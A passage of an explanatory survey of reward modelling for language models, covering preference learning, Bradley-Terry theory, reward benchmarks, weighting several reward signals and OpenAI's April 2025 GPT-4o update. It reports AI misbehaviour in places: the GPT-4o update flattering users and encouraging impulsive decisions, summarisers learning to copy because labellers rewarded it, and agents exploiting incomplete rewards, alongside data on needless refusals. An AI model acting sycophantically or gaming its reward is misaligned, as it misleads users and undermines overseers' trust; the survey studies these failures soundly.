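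The researchers trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the program drew about ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the choice probability to 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05. This reduces the effect of mistaken answers on the fit. Suppose the predictor scores one clip 10 points higher than another, and a person picks the lower-scoring clip. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the gradient with respect to the score difference is close to its maximum size. The adjusted model gives it a probability of about 5%, and the gradient is less than a thousandth as large.

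On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested synthetic answers, from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot. There they were clearly better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

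Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents improved substantially on most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

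The method is most useful for goals that have no formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results aren't evidence of how well the method works with untrained users.

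"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the system with parts removed one at a time. The agent performed poorly when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. A trained agent reaches situations that an untrained one never does, so comparisons of early clips capture only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, because people see these rallies and can prefer other clips.

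Choosing pairs by disagreement helped less than expected and did worse than random choice on some tasks. The researchers call their method a crude approximation of how useful each question would be. Using clips mattered more, since single frames would have required far more comparisons to get the same result on the robotics tasks. The researchers also tried fitting the predictor to exact numerical scores instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

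Human judgement had been the expensive part of such systems, but here it cost about as much as the computing. The researchers estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the day of computer time needed to train one Atari agent cost about $25.

### A reward model made from a language model

A robot's reward predictor can start from random parameters, but scoring text requires knowledge of language that a reward model can't learn from a few thousand comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore built their reward model from GPT-2, a language model already trained to predict text from the web.

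GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the version they used, which has 774 million parameters, the last layer produces a list of 1,280 numbers for each token. The language model normally uses this list to predict the next token. Ziegler and colleagues gave it another use, a scalar head that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

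r(x, y) = w·h(x, y).

The reward is still linear in its features, but the network's 1,280 numbers h(x, y) replace the hand-chosen features φ(x, y). The head's weights start at random, and training adjusts both these weights and the network that computes the features.

The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but an engineer can no longer read what people value from the weights. Nobody chose what each feature represents, and one feature may respond to a mixture of accuracy, tone and sentence length. The size of a weight also means nothing by itself, because training can double a feature and halve its weight without changing any reward. When the network learns its features, the log-likelihood can have local maxima below the global one, so two training runs can end with different reward functions.

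The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the same as for value weights. The network scores each answer separately with the same parameters. The rejected answers may come from the current model, an older version, human writers or a program designed to produce tempting mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that their source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

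Reading a long prompt takes time, so asking people about several answers at once is efficient. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four answers and asked them to pick the best. The softmax formula gives the probability of each choice under Luce's model. Other developers ask for a full ranking, which for four answers contains six pairwise preferences.

The comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward, so developers have to choose one. In the running example, subtracting the reference policy's average reward of 2.98 gives A −0.20, B 0.20 and C 0.61. Ziegler and colleagues also scaled the rewards to a variance of 1. Here that means dividing by 0.27, which gives −0.75, 0.75 and 2.24. The subtraction doesn't affect the trained policy, but the division does. Training with β = 1 on the scaled rewards gives the same policy as training with β = 0.27 on the original ones. After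 scaling, the difference between two rewards also no longer equals the log-odds of a person's choice.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, each token is an action, but the reward model scores only the finished text. Another network, the value function, estimates the final score from unfinished text, which lets the training algorithm estimate whether each token raised or lowered the expected score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) initialized this network with the reward model's parameters. They kept it separate from the policy because updates to a shared network could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

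Both projects subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at very different distances from the reference policy, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance instead. After each update, the program raised β by up to 2% if the policy was too far from the reference and lowered it by up to 2% if it was too close.

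### From story endings to InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the procedure to a much wider range of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT, which they trained from the language model GPT-3. The three projects grew in scale as follows:

| Project | Task | Parameters | Human judgements | Result with human judges |
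|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing stories in a given style | 774 million | 5,000 choices per style | Beat the untuned model 86–88% of the time |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | The smaller model beat human-written summaries 61% of the time |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | The largest model beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time |

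Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise articles, using 60,000 human judgements. The models became what they call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article but skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The models had learned to copy because labellers rewarded it, although the researchers didn't want this.

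Part of the problem was that people disagreed about the task. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four answers themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the time on the sentiment of story endings.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with the labellers, training them with detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Chance agreement on pairs is 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. High agreement also makes the reward model more faithful to the researchers' idea of a good summary, which other people may not share.

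Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and supervised training on about 13,000 prompts produced the reference policy. Contractors then ranked answers to train the reward model. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 more prompts, with no human labels, and the reward model scored its answers. People preferred answers from the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, with 175 billion.

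Labellers also preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 71% of cases when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training worsened performance on some standard language tests, but mixing in updates on the original pretraining text recovered much of the loss without lowering the labellers' ratings.

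Labellers who had taken no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the habits of particular people. Still, Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with "any broader notion of 'human values'".

### Why one comparison per answer can be enough

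Each answer in these datasets usually appears in only one or a few comparisons, which seems far too few to score it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in over 1.7 million comparisons, on average more than 26,000 each. To estimate separate scores for N competitors from random pairs, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as N log N, but a typical reward-model dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N answers.

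The reward model scores all answers with the same network parameters, so a choice between two poems about goldfish also affects the scores of other poems with similar features. This allows the model to learn from a dataset in which each answer appears in only one comparison. Fitting a separate score for each answer would fail on such data, because every answer has either won or lost its only comparison, which violates Ford's condition for finite scores. Springall's variant of the Bradley-Terry model also shared parameters across items, but it calculated their scores from measured variables.

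Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn rewards from comparisons. They train a small network to predict rewards from fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each prompt and answer. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and people's choices are rarely near-certain, the learned reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is weakest for pairs with very different rewards, because a small error in a probability close to 0 or 1 causes a large error in the log-odds.

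The proof explains why the method can work, but not why it works with datasets of realistic size. Its error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and k is larger for smoother rewards. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, halving the bound would take about 2²⁵¹ times as much data. In practice, 40,000 comparisons are often enough to train a useful reward model, presumably because pretraining has already put the relevant distinctions into a small part of the embedding. The theorem does not assume this, and Sun and colleagues do not analyze how the features are learned.

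### Whether the Bradley-Terry model is needed

Sun and colleagues also argue that a developer who only wants the best answer needs a reward that ranks answers correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. Any learned reward that ranks answers in the same order as the true reward will select the same answer. This allows a simpler method, in which developers label each answer separately as "won" or "lost", train an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier doesn't need pairs of answers, and developers can use standard methods such as decision trees.

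They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. The prompts came from two public datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had released in 2022. Language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. An existing reward model, with noise added, simulated the annotator. The two approaches were tested with best-of-500 sampling, and the same existing reward model scored the final answers. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the annotator made more errors, but the Bradley-Terry model came out ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

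Error rates above 10% are common among human annotators, which favours the classifier. But an answer's chance of winning also depends on which answers it is compared with. In the first version of the running example, the accurate version wins 60 of its 100 comparisons, and the detailed version wins 120 of its 200. Both win 60% of the time, so a classifier gives them equal scores, although most people who compared them directly chose the accurate one. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the accurate version having been compared only with a strong alternative. This problem mostly disappears if the pairs are random, as in the experiments.

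Ranking answers correctly is enough for best-of-n, but a KL-regularised policy also depends on how far apart the rewards are. A classifier that gets every ranking right could still produce a policy that favours a slightly better answer too strongly. Sun and colleagues did not test this because training a separate policy for each of their runs would have taken too many resources. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a more general approach, deriving the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a wider family of probabilistic reward models.

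Their other proposal is to compare answers to different prompts. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often almost equally good, so annotators are likely to make errors. If reward differences follow a bell curve about as wide as the annotator's noise, the annotator labels only about 67% of pairs correctly. Pairs from different prompts differ more on average, and in the experiments they produced better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were alike. In principle, they also determine the constant that could otherwise be added to all the rewards for a prompt without changing any comparison. But the simulated annotator had a score for every answer and could compare any two, while a person may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a correct tax calculation.

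### Values that come from the base model

A reward model that gets its features from a language model may also inherit some of that model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading public reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

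Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". To see whether this was typical, Christian and colleagues used a word list from psychology that sorts words into agency (such as success and skill) and communion (such as family and friendship). Over 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical convention, and it reversed, as expected, when the question was about the worst thing ever.

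The same pattern appeared in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues used the formula behind DPO to calculate the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, giving little weight to words that neither model was likely to produce. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead only of a formatting symbol. When they repeated this for 21 pairs of models from the two families, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair.

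The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more data made the gap smaller, and with about 100,000 comparisons the two were close. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its biases.

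One possible explanation is that the comparisons don't fully identify the reward function. Most public comparisons are about ordinary requests, and few trade freedom against love, so training may leave the base model's existing tendency to favor one over the other mostly unchanged. The practical importance is harder to judge, because most requests don't call for one-word answers, and a difference in how a model scores "Freedom" need not affect how it scores a summary or a computer program. But the result shows that two developers can give the same people the same questions, fit the answers equally well and still end up with reward models that encode different values.

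### How accurate reward models are

People's disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict held-out comparisons. In the running example, the true weights would match only 80% of individual choices on the first question and 60% on the second, an average of 70%.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news article summaries, though its training had not included news articles. Labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. On Reddit posts, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

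In more specific tests, the larger reward model scored the original summary above a version that swapped people's roles, so that the wrong person did what the post described, 97.2% of the time. The reward model had also learned to favour longer summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary and the edits also shortened it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

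Later benchmarks remove the limit by replacing people's choices with answers that someone has checked. *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer on chat, reasoning and safety. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two successors. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle changes in content and ignores style, and RMB covers 49 practical situations.

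*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. In the sixth, called Ties, each prompt has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and all of them should score higher than any wrong one. The table shows the best reward model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

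| Part | Best reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | 84.1% | 79.5% |

Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop probably comes from requiring a model to pick the right answer over three wrong ones. A model that beats any single wrong answer 95% of the time, with independent errors, beats all three only 86% of the time. But results on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, were much worse than this effect would explain. The best reward model picked a wrong answer in a third of those cases.

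The base model again made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models and found that those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are themselves good at mathematics, so a reward model seems to inherit skills as well as values from its base model. One public training dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with facts, and combining them gave the best average.

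Benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. Accuracy is a much poorer guide to results in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench led to worse results.

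*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 to test language models that follow written guidance to choose directly among the four answers. Such judges need no scalar head or Bradley-Terry loss, but the guidance must still define what counts as good.

### Learned rewards and automatic checks

For some tasks, a developer can do without a learned reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run code against its tests, and use the result as the reward. Such a check has no bias towards length and inherits nothing from a base model. It can still be incomplete, since code may pass every test and fail on an untested case.

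RewardBench 2 suggests how much more accurate a program can be than a learned reward model. Malik and colleagues used short programs to decide which answers obeyed precise instructions. A few lines of code can check whether a text contains the letter u, but the best reward model of mid-2025 was right only two times in three on such instructions. Where such a program exists, there is little reason to train a policy on the reward model's score instead.

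The other parts of the benchmark cover qualities that programs alone can't reliably check. For factual errors, Malik and colleagues accepted a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. For safety, they used written criteria and then checked every example by hand. They also inspected every mathematics example, because automatically extracting the final answer from a text is unreliable. A developer who wants to reward these qualities needs a person's judgement or a model of it.

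Preference training still brought clear gains in experiments at the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the team worked. Before preference training, the institute's 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, had learned only from written examples and averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. DPO on preference data raised this to 60.3, and reinforcement learning with the best of 17 reward models did slightly better than DPO. According to the report, simpler methods such as DPO often work better than a separate reward model. But reward models have uses that DPO does not cover, such as filtering training data and choosing among several answers to a user's question.

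The two kinds of reward can also be used in the same pipeline. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists automatic checks as a possible source of preference labels, along with human annotators, experts and other AI systems. A program can mark a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one, and a reward model trained on such pairs can score solutions to problems with no known answer. The model will still make mistakes on new problems, but its training labels don't depend on whether an annotator could follow the proof.

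## Combining several values into one reward

When a reward model gives an answer one low number, the developer can't tell whether the answer was wrong, rude or just short. Many developers therefore score several qualities separately and add up the results:

R(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + …

This is the linear reward of the running example, with scores in place of measured features. A score may come from a reward model for one quality, from an automatic check, or from a language model that grades the answer against a written criterion. The developer can inspect each score and change a weight without collecting new comparisons, but still needs a way to set the weights.

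### Four sources of weights

The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. A developer might give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, train a policy, read its answers and adjust the weights. This is manageable with two or three values, but people find it hard to state how much each value matters as a number.

Another method is to fit the weights to comparisons, as OpenAI did in an early system for handling unsafe requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a written policy on which requests a model should refuse, and in what style. They broke this policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer, and these probabilities made up most of the features, of which there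 were about 20 for each type of request. The total reward was the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, plus the weighted sum of the features.

Nobody compared answers by hand to fit these weights. The written policy already ranks a brief, polite refusal above a preachy one, and a preachy one above harmful instructions, so a language model could write four answers of known rank for each of 6,700 prompts. For each pair, the loss was

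max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

Suppose the helpfulness model gives harmful instructions a score of 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The weighted features must score the refusal 2.5 higher than the harmful instructions before the loss reaches zero. Beyond that point the pair no longer affects the weights, whereas the logistic loss used for value weights would keep changing them slightly. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

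The researchers compared this system with two other models, one trained on human safety comparisons and one trained only for helpfulness. Team members judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training data | Answers with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

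Mu and colleagues combined the two columns into an F1 score, a kind of average that counts both equally. The rule-based reward scored highest, at 97.1, against 91.7 for the human comparisons. But weighting the two equally is a choice, and a developer who thought one percentage point of unsafe answers was more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals would prefer the model trained on human comparisons.

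Fixed weights are the same for every prompt, but accuracy matters more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a limerick. A third method uses a network to set the weights for each prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, scored each answer on 19 qualities, and a small network used the prompt to produce weights that added up to one. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also infers weights from the prompt, but as a probability distribution. A second network then computes the reward from the weights and a set of learned features, rather than simply multiplying the scores by the weights.

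Liu, Xu and colleagues use ratings of the chosen answer to teach the network what the weights should be. If that answer scores unusually high on honesty, training increases the weight on honesty. This inference is doubtful because both answers may have been equally honest, in which case honesty cannot explain the choice. The ratings in their dataset also came from GPT-4, so the network learns at best what mattered in GPT-4's judgments.

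The fourth source is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, often with a number of points for each. A language model can write the rubric and assign the points, but it is not clear that its points work much better than weighting all criteria equally. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with rubric rewards, once with equal weights and once with weights predicted by GPT-4o. The first model's average score over six benchmarks was 43.5 with equal weights and 43.3 with GPT-4o's. The second model scored 58.0 and 58.6, and the third scored 65.5 and 66.4.

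*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades agents that use software tools on four dimensions: choice of tools, the inputs the agent gives them, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each task, but the researchers chose the weights of the dimensions by comparing training runs. The weights are fixed for each type of task (harmful, sensitive or benign). This keeps the reward reproducible, whereas a language model that generated new weights for every task could reward the same behaviour differently in two similar cases.

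Training with this reward lowered the average risk score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model from 52.7% to 15.9% on four safety benchmarks, but also lowered its tool-use accuracy by about four points. A simpler reward, based on whether the agent refused and which tools it called, lowered the risk score to 24.2%. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the simpler reward led to a lower risk score than the rubric did, but the trained model scored zero on tool use. An agent that fails at using tools can do little harm, so a safety score alone would have ranked this model above the one trained with the rubric. These experiments compare whole reward designs and don't isolate the effect of fixing the weights.

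Separate scores also require ratings of individual attributes, which are scarcer than plain comparisons. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one network on both kinds of data. One output predicts which answer people prefer and the others predict the attribute ratings, all from the same internal features. The researchers report that the ratings make the preference output harder to exploit on unfamiliar kinds of data, and that the comparisons improve the attribute scores. They also report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

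### Weight and influence

A policy learns from differences in reward between answers, so a score's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. If the candidate answers typically differ by 0.1 in helpfulness and 0.5 in harmlessness, then helpfulness typically contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the difference in reward, and harmlessness contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, about twice as much despite its lower weight.

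Dividing each score by its spread would restore the intended weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related correction in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* and found that it can make rankings worse. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that satisfy it minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. With one language model as judge, gains averaged 22 on the judge's scale, with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal effects.

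For example, suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 10, 2 and 2. An answer that satisfies only the first criterion gets a higher reward than one that satisfies only the other two, because 10 is more than 2 + 2.

Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to a gain of 1. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly then fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. They attribute part of this drop to noise. If a judge's scores have random errors of about 3, dividing by a gain of 2 leaves errors of about 1.5, while dividing by a gain of 10 leaves errors of only about 0.3. A small gain often means that the criterion is hard for the judge to assess, and equalising the gains gives these uncertain scores as much influence as the confident ones.

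Reducing every score to yes or no did far worse, at 31.4% on the first dataset, because it produces many ties. The researchers' own method uses the typical high and low scores in the current group of answers to limit how far apart two answers can be on any one criterion. It ranked answers better than the other methods they compared. But they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer satisfies, so the experiment doesn't show how to combine criteria when people care about some more than others.

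Influence also changes during training. A model soon learns to write fluently and follow a format, while harder criteria stay unmet. Huang and colleagues therefore recompute the weights for each group of sampled answers:

1. Score the answers with the original weights.
2. For each criterion, average the scores, counting the answers with the highest rewards most. Dividing by the maximum score gives the criterion's saturation, P.
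3. Multiply each original weight by roughly (1 − P)², and rescale the weights so that their total stays the same.

If two criteria start with equal weights and are 90% and 50% saturated, their factors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the easier criterion gets 4% of the total weight and the harder one gets 96%.

Compared with the best fixed weights, this raised average benchmark scores by 2.2, 1.4 and 2.5 points on the three models. The researchers report gains in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but they count the better of two versions each time. In one combination, the version that started from equal weights scored 59.8, below the 60.2 of the best fixed weights. Because the new weights depend on how much room for improvement is left, a criterion that no answer can meet would keep most of the weight, however little people cared about it.

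### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update is a rare public description of weighted rewards in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce it, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

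OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals. These measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. The company writes that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour.

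The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. A new signal with a weight of 0.5 that scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher adds 0.25 to that answer's lead, so the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher overall. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not disclosed the real ones.

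OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval can be expected to do well on that measure.

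The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. Opinions differed on whether such data belongs in the reward. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In reactions collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

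### Reading weights out of preference data

Developers who train on a single set of comparisons don't set any weights, but the data still contain trade-offs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, recover them without deciding in advance which qualities to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model computes an embedding of each answer, and the program subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, learns 32 features from these differences. On average, four of them are active for any pair.
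2. Another language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature's activity on new pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

The first two steps don't use people's choices. They show which qualities vary within pairs, and therefore which preferences the dataset could reveal.

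The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the weights, expressed as changes in the chance of winning a comparison. LMArena is the newer name for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
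| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Responses that refuse a harmful request tend to win comparisons in HH-RLHF and lose them on LMArena. Jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix these datasets, and so average weights on refusals and jokes that have opposite signs.

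Movva and colleagues also used the LMArena result to repair the data. They found the pairs in which one answer refused and the other was most clearly unsafe, and reversed up to 1,000 of the recorded choices. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained with 1,000 choices reversed got 46.2% right, and accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. The reversals replaced the voters' preferences with the researchers' own judgement, which seems reasonable for dangerous requests but would be harder to defend for jokes.

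These weights describe correlations and can be misleading. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Its figure looks like hostility to environmentalism, but 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

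The features also captured, on average, only about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), compresses preference data into written principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the preference against refusals on LMArena.

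### Answers that no weights select

However the weights are chosen, a sum can rule out an answer that people want. In the running example, no weights could make the balanced answer B the sole winner. B can also lose outright, for example if a grader scores the answers from 0 to 1 for detail and accuracy and gives A (1, 0), B (0.45, 0.45) and C (0, 1). If the weights add up to one, B's reward is always 0.45, while A or C gets at least 0.5.

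Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, argue that sums have no notion of balance, because a gain on one quality can make up for any loss on another. A policy then improves whatever is easiest to improve. Their example is a support agent that learns to sound warm but gives no real help. They place sums in a larger family of rules, the power means. For two scores a and b, the mean is

M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p).

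With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which is 0.5 for A and C and 0.45 for B. Lower values of p penalise imbalance more. At p = 0.5, A and C fall to 0.25 while B stays at 0.45. As p goes to minus infinity, the mean approaches the lower of the two scores, which is 0 for A and C.

Tu and colleagues use this minimum to select training data. For each turn of a conversation, they sample eight replies, score them for progress on the task and for emotional quality, and rank them by the lower score. The best and worst become the chosen and rejected replies for DPO. The average lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64 in emotional support conversations and from 0.58 to 0.66 in price negotiations. These gains are relative to the models before this training, so they combine the effects of the minimum rule and of training on selected replies. The language model that judged the results had also selected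 the training data.

A minimum rule has drawbacks too. It ranks (0.46, 0.46) above (0.45, 1), giving up more than half a point of accuracy for a hundredth of a point of detail. It needs no weights, but 0.45 for detail must be as good as 0.45 for accuracy. With many criteria, the lowest score may simply be the judge's worst mistake. Huang and colleagues tested a rule based on the minimum, and another that gave certain criteria a veto. Both averaged about 3 to 5 points below the best fixed weights on each of the three models. Their benchmarks mostly measure overall quality, which a veto isn't meant to raise, but the results give some idea of how much overall quality these rules sacrifice.

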